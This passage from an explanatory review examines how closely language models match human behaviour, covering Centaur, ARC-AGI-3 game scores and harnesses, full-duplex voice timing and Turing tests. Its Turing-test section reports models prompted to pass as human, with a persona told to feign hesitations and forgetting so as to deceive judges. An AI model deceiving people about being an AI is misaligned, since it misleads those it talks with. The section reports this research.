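| Only the earlier choices and a minimal instruction | −0.26 |

Removing the instructions made little difference, as Liu and Ding had found. Removing what people saw and what they won made the predictions worse than guessing. Oh and Gobet conclude that the models use the content of the experiment, not just earlier choices. They add that Xie and Zhu's result held for the two sequential tasks it was based on, but not on average across the larger set.

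This experiment answers the strongest version of the shortcut argument well, but it shows only what information these models use, not how well a shortcut could predict choices. Losing information shouldn't by itself make a predictor worse than guessing, because it could always assign even odds. Negative values of R suggest that the unfamiliar wording also disrupted the models' predictions, since they had never been trained on such texts. A model trained from the start on earlier choices alone might do much better.

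Oh and Gobet also shuffled the order of earlier trials. This hardly changed the models' predictions in a task where people picked the odd one out from unrelated sets of three objects. It changed them a lot in a task where each offer of money now or later depended on the person's previous answer. A model that treated the choices in every session as habits would be unlikely to show this difference, although two tasks are a small sample.

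### Size and further training

Oh and Gobet trained fourteen models with between 135 million and 14 billion parameters. On new participants in known experiments, size made little difference, and fine-tuning mattered about ten times as much. The eight models they compared most closely scored between 0.509 and 0.537, while their 70-billion-parameter reproduction of Centaur scored 0.524. With larger adapters, a model with only 600 million parameters could match the reproduction.

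Model size mattered much more on 18 experiments that weren't in the training data. On these, the same eight models ranged from 0.788 to 1.033, and the largest model in each family was clearly the best. This is some of the better evidence for the claim about scale, and it contrasts with the inverse scaling that researchers found with reading times. But fine-tuning helped less on unfamiliar experiments. Only three of the fourteen fine-tuned models beat the best model without fine-tuning.

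The new experiments came from Psych-201, a larger collection with about 26 million responses from 208,021 people. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) used it to compare base models with versions that developers had trained further to follow instructions, reason or process images. Almost every base model predicted human choices better than its further-trained version. In the Qwen family, newer base models did better than older ones, while the gap between the base and instruction-trained versions widened.

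After a model was trained to give correct or helpful answers, its most likely answer matched people's less often. The training may also have made the model too certain to reflect how much people vary, but that alone would not have reduced how often its most likely answer matched theirs. The loss was greatest in language and reasoning tasks, where habits and biases often lead people away from the correct answer. This supports the expectation that reinforcement learning weakens the match between a model's outputs and people's, which a base model gets from predicting human text.

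The same study is partial evidence against the worry that Centaur had only learned quirks of its training data. On Psych-201 tasks that were new to it, Centaur predicted people's behavior better than its base model did, by a modest average of 0.28 standard deviations. However, the study measured one-step prediction, so it doesn't address the criticism that Centaur behaves unrealistically when it runs freely.

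It also found that giving a model a participant's age, nationality, education and other details barely improved its predictions of that participant's choices. A person's earlier choices may predict the next one better than such details do.

### Response times written as text

A language model can also generate response times directly if researchers write them into the text. Ngo, Sun and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Path to Intelligence* with data from hospital patients with electrodes in their brains. The patients watched a target on a screen and pressed a button when it changed colour, which happened after either half a second or a second and a half.

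Ngo and colleagues divided each trial into steps of 10 milliseconds and wrote out what happened at each step. If the colour changed at step 50 and the patient pressed the button at step 84, the response took about 340 milliseconds. They gave a language model one to six complete trials as examples, without fine-tuning it, and had it write a new one. With one example, the model's typical error was about 27 steps, or 270 milliseconds. With six, it was about 6 steps, or 60 milliseconds, and the spread of the generated response times resembled the patients'.

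So a model can learn roughly how long people take from very few examples. But the examples already contain human response times, and a rule that copied a typical delay from them might do nearly as well. The model also represents a 340-millisecond delay by producing a token for every empty step before the word "button", rather than by waiting that long. It has to produce all of these tokens however fast the computer is.

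The model produces the response time as just another answer, like the program that prints "Canberra, 1.4 seconds". Ngo and colleagues don't claim that language models do the task as people do. Their result shows an output match for recorded times, which is useful for simulating data but isn't a timing match.

### From a good fit to a process

In *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2026) use Pylyshyn's idea of strong equivalence to argue against Centaur. They imagine a demon that can describe exactly what an agent is doing in any experiment, including its procedure. The demon would say that people in a bandit task are trying to win points and people in a memory task are trying to remember, but that in all 160 experiments Centaur is reading the beginning of a story about a participant and predicting how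 the story continues.

The description is accurate, and it explains why Centaur can predict people in a memory task without forgetting anything. But it doesn't show whether Centaur uses a single procedure. Described at a similar level, a person in an online study also does the same thing every time, reading a screen and pressing keys. The procedure is single only if the computation between reading and responding stays the same across tasks. Oh and Gobet's results suggest that it changes in similar models, at least in which information affects the prediction.

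*Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that the method behind Centaur could model data from any source, human or not. The same network trained on pigeons' choices might predict those choices well. Centaur's success therefore shows that human choices have patterns a transformer can learn, but it provides much less evidence about why people have those patterns rather than others.

In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues argue that inferring human-like mechanisms from human-level performance is a fallacy. To support this, they gave five other language models a description of the two-step task and found that some predicted human choices about as well as Centaur, without any training on Psych-101. The argument is sound, but the experiment is weak. It used only 300 human decisions, and it estimated each model's probabilities by asking the same question 150 times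 at a setting that nearly always returns the most likely answer. A choice to which a model assigned a 60% probability could therefore look almost certain.

A better illustration comes from Binz and colleagues' own study of an experiment in which people chose between two products after seeing which of four experts had recommended each one. The experts differed in how often they were right. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 produced the hypothesis that people count the recommendations and follow the most reliable expert only if there is a tie. A formula based on this hypothesis fitted people's choices much worse than Centaur did, scoring 181.7 against 72.5 (lower is better).

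The researchers then looked at choices that Centaur had predicted well and the formula had not. In these cases, people had picked the product with fewer recommendations because a more reliable expert favoured it. So the researchers replaced the strict rule with a mixture:

score = σ(x₁ + x₂/2 + x₃/4 + x₄/8) + (1 − σ)(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄).

Each x is 1 if that expert recommends the product and 0 if not, with the most reliable expert first. σ is how much the person favours reliable experts over a simple count. Suppose the first and last experts recommend product A, and everyone except the first recommends product B. If σ is 0.5, A scores about 1.56 and B about 1.94, so the person should usually choose B. If σ is 0.9, A scores higher, at about 1.21 to B's 1.09.

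The new formula scored 71.7, about the same as Centaur. This is a good use of Centaur, because the researchers learned from its predictions that there was a pattern left to explain. But Centaur is a network with 70 billion parameters and the formula is one line of arithmetic, and they fitted the same choices about equally well. We can't tell from the fit which of them, if either, works through the problem as people do. To find out, researchers would need choices that the two predict differently, or evidence about the steps themselves, such as which expert's rating a person looks at first and how long they take to decide.

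## Learning an unfamiliar game by acting in it

In the experiments used to train Centaur, people received instructions on what they could do and what they were trying to achieve. Someone who starts a video game without a manual has to discover both by trying things and watching what happens. A model playing such a game also has to continue from its own moves, as in a free-running simulation.

### Games without instructions

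ARC-AGI-3, a set of such games, is the interactive successor to the coloured-grid puzzles that researchers used to compare trace length with human response times. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes games played on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, click on a cell or undo a move, but is not told what these actions do or how to win. The designers avoided words, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", so players have to rely on basic ideas about objects, space and motion.

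*How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (Liu, Warrier and colleagues, 2026) describes one game in which clicking a green support removes it, and the player's character moves upwards when gravity is reversed. Each game starts with an easy level, and later levels add rules or combine earlier ones.

The ARC Prize Foundation had ten members of the public try each game and kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. Every game is therefore solvable, though not by everyone. In the foundation's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, six of the ten people who tried the game vc33 finished all seven levels, and one finished none.

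### Scoring by actions

The score depends on how many levels a model completes and how many actions it needs. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, the score for level l is

sₗ = (hₗ / aₗ)²,

where aₗ is the model's number of actions and hₗ is the median number among people who completed that level on their first try. An unfinished level scores zero. The score for the game is an average in which later levels count for more:

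game score = Σ l·sₗ / Σ l.

Suppose a game has six levels. A model matches the human median on the first three, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and fifth, and never finishes the sixth. Its level scores are 1, 1, 1, 0.25, 0.25 and 0, so its game score is

(1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25 + 5 × 0.25 + 0) / 21 ≈ 0.39, or 39%.

A model can earn slightly more than 1 on a level by beating the median player, but its score for a game cannot exceed 100%. ARC Prize originally used the second-best player as the human baseline, which was a harder standard.

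Under these rules, a model could write 10,000 tokens of reasoning before every move without losing a point, so the score doesn't measure timing.

### From under 1% to 100%

When the foundation tested four leading models at launch in March 2026, the best scored 0.5%. The table shows how quickly this changed. The "standard" setup is the same for every model, and the "adapted" setup uses features OpenAI built for its own models.

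| 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | – |

The September results come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra at its highest reasoning effort used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes an AI newsletter, reported the November scores. In December, *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the team Tufa Labs had won the year's separate ARC-AGI-3 competition with a score of 72.56%, using a system that can run offline.

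By this measure, the best models now learn new games at least as efficiently as people do, and GPT-6 Astra uses far fewer actions than people.

### Whether the setup is part of the model

A model needs software, often called a harness, to show it the game and carry out its moves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives the company's view of what was wrong with the standard harness. After each move, the harness deleted the model's private reasoning and kept only the moves and brief notes. A person playing this way would forget the reasons for each move as soon as they made it. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record once it grew past 175,000 characters.

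OpenAI changed the software to keep the model's reasoning and to replace old parts of a long record with a summary, which is called compaction. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it wrote about a sixth as many tokens. Keeping the reasoning lets later forward passes build on earlier ones, which is also how written reasoning gets around a model's fixed number of layers.

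TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% on the adapted setup with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than on the standard setup at maximum effort. A good record of the game so far seems to matter more than long deliberation before each move. But the headline overstates the harness's role. The same two settings took GPT-5.6 Sol only to 38.3%, on public games that are easier than the unreleased ones used for official scores, so most of the remaining improvement must have come from the newer model.

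The adapted setup seems fairer for a comparison with people, because it tells the model nothing about the game and the human players also kept their memories between moves. However, the result applies to a transformer combined with software that manages its memory, not to the transformer alone.

Other harnesses supply more than memory. NVIDIA (2026) reported that its agent system raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%, and the system in *Schema* (2026) has a model write a program that reproduces the game's rules. A harness can also contain its designers' own ideas about how to play, and the results then reflect the harness more than how the model learns. In the foundation's early tests, for example, one harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game and left it at 0% on another.

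### How people and models explore

A high score on ARC-AGI-3 does not show that a model plays like a human. OpenAI estimates from the official game logs that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games, because people leave levels unfinished and the formula heavily penalizes extra actions. A model that played like the average tester would also score about 48%. A model that scores 100% might still play like an unusually good human, so researchers have to examine the moves themselves to judge whether its play is human-like.

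Liu and colleagues asked people to think aloud as they played. They collected 144 successful runs from 64 people across the 25 public games, with speech matched to each action. They compared these with published records of model runs, including 119 successful runs that used three specialised harnesses. A language model did much of the labelling, and the researchers checked samples of its labels.

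| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with an analogy to something outside the game | 26% | 22% |
| Runs with a rough, qualitative description of a rule | 50% | 14% |
| Failed attempts at a goal, per run | 7.0 | 6.9 |
| Share of these followed by recovery | 91% | 89% |
| False beliefs about the rules, per run | 0.1 | 5.0 |
| Slips such as clicking in the wrong place, per run | 0.9 | 0.06 |

Both people and models tested hypotheses and usually recovered when a plan failed. They also sometimes compared the games to ones they already knew. One person took an object for a teleport pipe like those in the Mario games, then dropped the idea when it didn't work, and one model compared a different game to peg solitaire. The two groups had matching numbers of failed attempts, but this is weaker evidence of similarity than it looks, because the human runs averaged about 950 actions while the model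 runs averaged about 400 across the full set.

People and models differed more in how they described rules. In a maze game, a person described an enemy as following their path and planned to lead it on a detour, without working out how far behind it would be. A model playing the same game recorded a patrolling enemy's route as five row numbers and worked out that a round trip took eight moves. Part of this difference may come from the input. The standard ARC-AGI-3 interface gives a model the grid as text, from which it can read exact positions, while a person sees a picture. Harnesses that have the model write a program also encourage precision.

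The difference in false beliefs is harder to interpret because models write down their conclusions, where researchers can check them, while people leave many of theirs unspoken. Participants said 79 times that they didn't understand a rule and had no explanation, compared with 29 times in the models' records.

Liu and colleagues also found that 41% of people's information-seeking actions were exploration without any hypothesis, just to see what would happen, compared with 11% of the models'. But another 36% of the models' actions fell into a mixed category that contained hardly any human actions. If most of those included some open-ended exploration, the difference would disappear.

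The comparison has other limits. All the human runs were successful, and the instructions asked participants to explain their thoughts in detail rather than finish quickly, which may have changed how they played. The models also had different harnesses and computation limits. The study is good evidence that successful people and successful models leave different records, but it is weaker evidence about what causes the difference.

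### Choosing what to learn

Each ARC-AGI-3 game has a hidden goal that its designer chose. People also choose their own goals, and *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models choose goals in a similar way.

They used an alchemy game in which 175 people had earlier learned to brew six potions. Each potion required two or four ingredients in a fixed order. After some practice, the players had 144 turns. On each turn, they chose a potion, guessed its recipe and found out whether they were right. They could spend every turn on one easy potion or try to learn all six. At the end, they took a surprise test on every recipe. Nobody had offered them a reward for learning the recipes, so their choices mostly reflected their own interest.

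Five models played a text version 50 times each. Goal variety in the table is the entropy of the choices, calculated with natural logarithms. It is 0 for a player who always picks the same potion and about 1.79 for one who picks all six equally often.

| | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3 32B | Centaur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct while learning | 40% | 70% | 87% | 7% | 68% | 26% |
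| Correct in the surprise test | 64% | 99% | 22% | 16% | 19% | 17% |
| Chose the same potion again | 54% | 53% | 93% | 93% | 94% | 35% |
| Goal variety | 1.67 | 1.51 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 1.41 |

GPT-5 usually found one easy recipe and repeated it. Its success rate during learning was therefore more than twice that of humans, but by the end it had learned little more than one recipe in six. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also kept choosing one potion, usually without finding its recipe. Centaur varied its goals but learned little.

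Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to people in its choice of goals, but nearly all of its runs ended with a perfect test score, while human scores varied widely. When the researchers told it to reason step by step, it repeated a potion on 30% of turns, which was further from the human rate of 54%, but the overall variety of its goals became closer to people's.

People also often searched for recipes systematically. They tried the first ingredient with the second, then the first with the third, and so on down the screen, so they only had to remember where they were in the sequence. On average, people did this about 13 times, and no model averaged more than 4. A model that can see every earlier attempt doesn't need this strategy. But when Molinaro and colleagues cut the models' record to as few as 12 turns, the models didn't start searching systematically. The researchers acknowledge that a shortened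 record is a crude imitation of human memory, but the result suggests that limiting memory isn't enough to produce the strategies people use to cope with limited memory.

In a second task, players filled fishing nets with one kind of animal and lost their progress if they switched to another. People stuck with a choice for too long, and GPT-5 did so even more. Centaur switched too early, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 32B showed roughly the same bias as people. But the human data were already public, so a model might have seen them in training.

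All these models are older than the ones that mastered ARC-AGI-3, and GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning. Newer models may choose goals differently, but we can't tell from their ARC-AGI-3 scores, because a player can get full marks by pursuing only the designer's goal.

### Learning that lasts

When a standard model learns a game, its weights don't change. It keeps what it has found out in its context, the text it receives as input. If it restarts the game with an empty context, it has to discover the rules again.

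Learning within a context is most like holding a new rule in mind while using it, although what the model loses depends on the software. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra later abandoned a rule it had apparently understood in 55 of 221 cases on the standard setup, but in only 4 of 132 on the adapted one. This comparison is rough because the two setups left different amounts of evidence. Still, the standard setup cuts off the oldest text, whereas a person's memory fades gradually and keeps some things better than others.

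Training changes the weights and its effects last, so it is more like the slow learning through which people acquire a language or a skill. The older puzzles represent colours as numbers, and *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Gemini 3 used the correct colour for each number although the prompt hadn't mentioned the code. The model had probably learned the code in training. The foundation keeps most of its games private so that models can't learn them this way.

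People do both kinds of learning at once. After an evening with a new game, a player no longer thinks about the keys, and the next day they remember most of the rules without notes. Compaction doesn't reproduce this, because the model must reread its summary at every step. Test-time training, which briefly updates a model's weights while it works on a new task, is closer. It helped competitors reach 53.5% on the original ARC puzzles in 2024. But ARC-AGI-3 can't be used to measure whether a model retains a game as people do, because ARC Prize counts only a player's first run.

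Success in these games counts against Landgrebe and Smith's claim that engineers couldn't build a machine to match even a parrot facing a new foraging problem. Models with fixed weights now work out unfamiliar rules and goals from feedback, often with fewer actions than people need. ARC Prize cautions that the games are predictable and closed-ended, unlike most of the world. The screen also doesn't change until the next move, so a model can pause for any length of time without consequence, which a person in a conversation can't do.

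## Conversation in real time

If you ask a friend to help you move house, a "yes" that comes after a long pause can sound reluctant. A model that reproduces human conversation must therefore match human timing as well as choose the right words.

### How people take turns

Tanya Stivers and colleagues recorded informal conversations in ten languages for a study published in 2009. The typical gap between turns was about 200 milliseconds, ranging from 7 milliseconds in Japanese to 470 in Danish.

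Levinson and Torreira (2015), in *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language*, point out that someone who replies 200 milliseconds after the other person stops can't have waited until then to plan the reply. Preparing even a short utterance takes about 600 milliseconds, so they must have begun planning about 400 milliseconds before the other person finished. They have to prepare their own words while following what the other person is saying and predicting when it will end.

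Other researchers object that the length of a gap isn't enough to show when planning began. A stock reply like "yeah" may also need much less than 600 milliseconds. But it is hard to see how people could give longer, more specific answers so quickly without some planning in advance.

People also talk during each other's turns. They say "mm-hm" to show they are listening, which researchers call backchanneling, and they sometimes interrupt or start a moment too early. Speakers correct themselves mid-sentence, sometimes because of how the listener reacts.

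### Why waiting for the end doesn't work

An ordinary chatbot can't react to the user while it writes a reply, and Thinking Machines Lab's *Interaction Models* (2026) points out that it also perceives nothing until the user has finished typing or speaking. It therefore can't start planning its reply before the user finishes, as people do.

Most commercial voice systems work around this with a separate component that detects speech and treats a long enough silence as the end of a turn. A system that waits for 700 milliseconds of silence can't reply within 200 milliseconds, however fast the model is, and it will still cut off a person who stops for a second to remember a name. A shorter wait would make replies faster but cause more interruptions. People largely avoid this problem by also using the words and intonation to judge whether a turn is over.

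### Listening and speaking at once

Full-duplex speech models process incoming and outgoing sound at the same time. An early example was Moshi, which the French laboratory Kyutai released in 2024. It repeats the same steps every 80 milliseconds:

1. An encoder turns the latest 80 milliseconds of the user's sound into a few tokens.
2. A transformer takes in these tokens along with the tokens for its own most recent sound.
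3. It predicts a text token for what it is about to say, if anything, and then the tokens for its next slice of sound.
4. A decoder turns the sound tokens into 80 milliseconds of audio.

The new slice can contain speech, a "mm-hm" or silence, so the model can start or stop talking at any of its 12.5 steps per second. If the user interrupts, the next step's input includes the interruption, and the model can stop in the middle of a word. Each step also has a fixed duration, unlike an ordinary text token, so a faster chip wouldn't speed up Moshi's conversation. This kind of exchange is much closer to the continuous mutual influence that the dynamical hypothesis emphasises.

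Kyutai put Moshi's minimum delay at 160 milliseconds before computing time. Collecting a slice of sound takes 80 milliseconds, and the other 80 come from a built-in lag between the first tokens for a sound and the tokens that add its finer detail. Computing time brought the total to about 200 milliseconds. That is as fast as a typical human reply, but it is only a minimum, and the model may stay silent for longer.

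Other systems keep a conventional pipeline and add a module that controls when the system speaks. *HiThink Turn*, a September 2026 paper on one such module, reports an average delay of 0.625 seconds when sound is processed in 240-millisecond slices, and attributes 0.160 seconds of this to the model. The rest is presumably spent on other stages, such as producing the reply and turning it into speech. When the system could act as soon as it detected an interruption, instead of waiting until it judged that a response was due, its average decision time fell from 3.38 to 1.32 seconds.

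Full-duplex models reached a mass audience in July 2026, when GPT-Live began to power ChatGPT's voice mode. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Live* (2026) says the model can listen and speak at the same time and use phrases like "mhmm" to show that it is paying attention. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* explains that GPT-Live passes harder questions to a separate reasoning model, GPT-5.5, which works in the background. A hard question may therefore cause a real delay, as it does with people, but if the voice model says "let me think" during the delay, the other model is doing the thinking.

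### Pauses, interruptions and "mm-hm"

Full-Duplex-Bench is a common test of these systems. *An LLM Is All You Need* (2026) describes its first version, which measures how often a model takes the turn in four situations. The model should start talking when the user has finished or interrupted it, but not when the user has only paused or when at most an "mm-hm" is needed. The test has 727 clips. *TASTE2* (2026) notes that the clips of finished turns, and some of those with pauses, come from CANDOR, a collection of natural conversations.

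*D2* (2026) describes a method for turning a turn-based speech model into a full-duplex one. Its results show why the four situations need to be considered together:

| | Qwen3-Omni-D2 | BayLing-Duplex |
|---|---|---|
| Took the turn when the user had finished | 99.2% | 85.7% |
| Average delay | 0.52 s | 5.57 s |
| Responded after an interruption | 99.5% | 100% |
| Average delay | 0.40 s | 5.19 s |
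| Stayed silent while the user paused | 21.3% | 72.2% |

The first model replies almost as promptly as a Danish speaker, but it also starts talking in nearly four out of five pauses. A system that spoke at every silence would score 100% on replying to finished turns and 0% on staying quiet during pauses, so this model may be fast partly because it doesn't wait to see whether the speaker has finished. The second model interrupts much less, but it takes more than five seconds to reply, long enough that most people would ask whether it was still there.

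Thinking Machines Lab expects that if interaction is part of the model itself, scaling will make the model better at interacting as well as smarter. So far, though, good timing seems to need its own training. *DuplexSLA* (2026) found that open-source full-duplex models did very badly on pauses unless they had been specifically trained to handle them. Its own system handled 98% of backchannels correctly, while none of the systems it was compared with managed more than 40%. *Context Spanning* (2026) used human conversations from CANDOR to teach a model to give backchannels. The model gave more of them, but it also took the turn more often when it should have kept listening.

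Most of these scores compare systems with each other, not with people. Full-Duplex-Bench treats every reply during a pause as a mistake, although people sometimes reply during pauses too. It also counts shorter delays as better, with no lower limit. *Context Spanning* lists delays of 0.064 to 1.301 seconds after a finished turn. A system that answered every question after 0.064 seconds would score very well, but people take longer to answer some questions than others.

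The measure of backchannel timing does use a human standard. It compares the distribution of the model's backchannels over time, Q, with the human distribution, P, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M), where M = (P + Q)/2.

D is the KL divergence. With base-2 logarithms, the measure is 0 if the two distributions are the same and 1 if they never overlap. If people place 80% of their "mm-hm"s in the first half of a clip and 20% in the second, while a model splits them evenly, the measure is about 0.07. A model that said "mm-hm" as often as people do, but only at moments when people never do, would score 1. A similar measure for the gaps between turns would be a much better test of how closely a model matches human timing than the average delay is.

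### A spoken Turing test

In a Turing test, judges try to tell a machine from a person by its conversation. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Machine?*, ran a spoken version with nine voice systems. Volunteers recorded conversations with the systems, most between 20 and 60 seconds long, and 397 judges listened to a mix of these and conversations between people. The judges took the systems for human between 7% and 31% of the time, and real people for human 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese.

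Raters scored the systems close to people for logical coherence and for remembering earlier parts of the conversation. The main problems were that the systems spoke with too regular a rhythm, rarely hesitated or said "um", and agreed and apologised too much.

Li and colleagues evened out the gaps between turns in the recordings, partly to remove the effects of slow internet connections. They also left out many of the human conversations with interruptions, because many of the systems couldn't yet imitate interruptions. The test therefore shows little about the timing of turns, and the systems failed it even though these changes made it easier for them. All nine systems are older than GPT-Live, which might do better.

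### Typed conversation

Language models do far better in writing. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, report experiments first released in 2025. A judge exchanged messages with a person and a model at the same time on a split screen and had five minutes to decide which was the person. The participants were 126 undergraduates and 158 people recruited online, who served as judges and human witnesses in 1,023 games.

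Some models received only a minimal prompt, which told them to convince the judge that they were human and gave some background information. Others also received a persona, a young introvert who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, the researchers included ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. They later ran a 15-minute version with 205 new participants, replacing GPT-4.5, which was no longer available, with GPT-5. The table shows how often judges picked the machine as the human:

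| | 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 56% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, minimal prompt | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5, minimal prompt | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o, minimal prompt | 21% | – |

The persona doubled GPT-4.5's success rate. Bergen said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that models can appear human-like but may be less able to work out how to do so. A newer model may have overcome this limitation. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) ran a test in Finnish. They described the experiment to ChatGPT 5.2, which then wrote its own persona. The games lasted 30 to 100 minutes. At the end, 17 judges identified the human correctly, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided.

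There were so few games that the Finnish judges' true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to two-thirds. But some of their methods clearly misled them. They took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human writer in 23 rounds and were right in only two.

### Timing by formula

The typed tests contain almost no evidence about timing. Jones and Bergen's software briefly delayed each of the model's messages, based on the number of characters in that message and the one before it. "What's your name?" and "What's 17 × 23?" are about the same length, as are the answers "Dan" and "391", so the software would have sent both answers after nearly the same delay. Most people would need much longer to answer the second question.

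The delay was a sensible precaution, because an instant reply would have revealed the model regardless of its content. But the researchers' formula set the timing, not the model. Even if judges found the timing natural, this would show only that people accept a rough imitation of typing speed. In the Finnish test, both answers appeared on the judge's screen at the same time, so judges had no difference in timing to notice. The software also gave the model the length of the human's answer.

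The format removed other kinds of timing too. Jones and Bergen's participants could send only one message at a time, so neither side could add an afterthought or interrupt. The judge saw only finished messages, without the pauses and deletions made while typing them.

### Whether fooling a judge shows more than output match

Jones and Bergen argue that superficial tricks can't fully explain the models' success, because the judge can ask anything and compares the model directly with a real person. To pass, the model has to seem more human than about half of the people it competes with. Segersven and Henttonen add that talking like a member of a community normally takes tacit knowledge that people acquire by living in it, so calling a good performance mimicry understates what it requires.

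These are good reasons to think that the models have learned a great deal about how people write to each other, but they don't even show that the models' output fully matches people's. If GPT-4.5's messages had been just like the human witnesses', judges would have picked it as the human half the time, not 73% of the time. Reversing every verdict would have identified the human in 73% of the games, so the two sets of messages were detectably different.

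According to Jones and Bergen, this happens because judges compare each witness with their own idea of how people and AI systems behave. Some judges picked ELIZA as the human because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI. The human witnesses had no instructions to play a slangy introvert, as GPT-4.5 did, and they might have done as well if they had tried.

The case that models match the human process is weaker still. Judges see only the messages, which leaves the test open to the philosopher Ned Block's objection that the right behaviour can come from the wrong kind of process. In the Finnish test, for example, the model's persona included instructions to add small hesitations, avoid understanding everything too quickly, and forget details now and then. But the software gave the model the earlier questions and its own answers at every turn, so it could claim to have forgotten something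 that was still in its input, whereas a person who forgets what they said ten minutes ago can't easily get it back. A longer game would test whether the model could keep up the imitation, but not whether its hesitations and lapses had the same causes as a person's.

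## What a test must show beyond surface imitation

Ned Block set out the objection to conversation tests in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), with the help of an imaginary machine.

### A machine that looks up its answers

People can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour. Block imagines programmers listing all those in which one side always replies sensibly, perhaps by working out what a particular person, such as his Aunt Bertha, would say. A machine stores the list. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the second sentence of that conversation. When the judge replies, the machine picks from the conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on. It can pass any hour-long test, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the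 thinking in advance.

Block's argument shows that sensible conversation doesn't guarantee any particular process behind it. Measuring pauses wouldn't change this, since the programmers could also list how long Aunt Bertha would take to give each answer. Block still accepts that a nonhuman process can be intelligent. In the same paper, he imagines Martians who behave like people but process information differently, and says it would be chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent.

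*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the linguistic behaviour of Block's machine, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. But whether two systems work the same way is a narrower question than whether either is intelligent. Block's example is still relevant to the narrower question because it shows that two systems can say the same things and work differently.

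A common objection is that nobody could build the machine. On one estimate Block considers, there are 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences, and so 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations of 100 sentences, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible to be a counterexample to a claim about what intelligence is.

For a claim about real language models, physical limits do matter. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculates how long a test such a table could pass. Speech carries roughly 16.7 bits of information per second, so the table has to double in size every 0.06 seconds of conversation. The longest test it can cover, in seconds, is

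t = log₂(bits of storage) / 16.7.

Even if the table filled the universe, with one bit in every Planck volume (a cube about 10⁻³⁵ metres across), it would run out after about 37 seconds. Signals also need time to cross the machine, which reduces the limit to about 27 seconds.

A model that holds a five-minute conversation therefore isn't looking up whole conversations. It must compute its replies, but it could do so by many procedures, most of them nothing like a person's. Block suggests, for example, a machine that would need much less storage, combining some stored conversations with tricks like those of the chatbot ELIZA.

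### Four stages of a comparison

Shah and colleagues divide the comparison of a model with people into four stages. Their example is Raven's Progressive Matrices, a reasoning test in which a person works out which item completes a pattern of shapes.

1. Adapt the task. Researchers replaced the shapes with digits so that a language model could read them. The new version has to keep the relationships between the items, the tempting wrong options and the range of difficulty.
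2. State the linking hypothesis. The researchers might compare people's answers with the model's answers or with the surprisal of each option. They might also compare response times with the length of the reasoning trace.
3. Measure the fit. The model's accuracy, errors and effort should change with the complexity of the pattern as people's do. A high overall fit isn't enough, because most experiments depend on a few critical comparisons, and a model can get those wrong while fitting everything else.
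4. Compare rival models. If one model fits, this shows only that such a system can produce the human pattern. Comparing it with other models, or with versions of itself that lack some component, can show what the pattern depends on.

The fourth stage says the most about process, as in Timkey and colleagues' experiment with limits on the number of parses.

### What the result has to include

The stages describe how to run a comparison, but showing that a model reproduces human dynamics also requires certain results. Researchers should first say how strong a claim they are testing. Otherwise, a correlation between tokens and seconds, which concerns relative effort, can easily be mistaken for evidence that the model thinks at a human pace.

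They also need a noise ceiling, because a correlation of 0.5 could come from a poor model or from a good one compared with very noisy data. One method is to split the participants at random into two halves and correlate the halves' average responses. Averages from half the people are noisier than averages from everyone, so researchers correct the correlation r with the Spearman–Brown formula:

reliability = 2r / (1 + r).

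If the halves correlate at 0.8, the reliability of the full data is about 0.89.

Simple baselines, such as word length or a rule that repeats the last choice, show how much of the fit requires a language model. An untrained network shows how much comes from the network's structure and the regression alone. Hadidi and colleagues' baseline used no information about language, yet it matched GPT-2 XL's fit to brain recordings when the data were poorly split into training and test sets.

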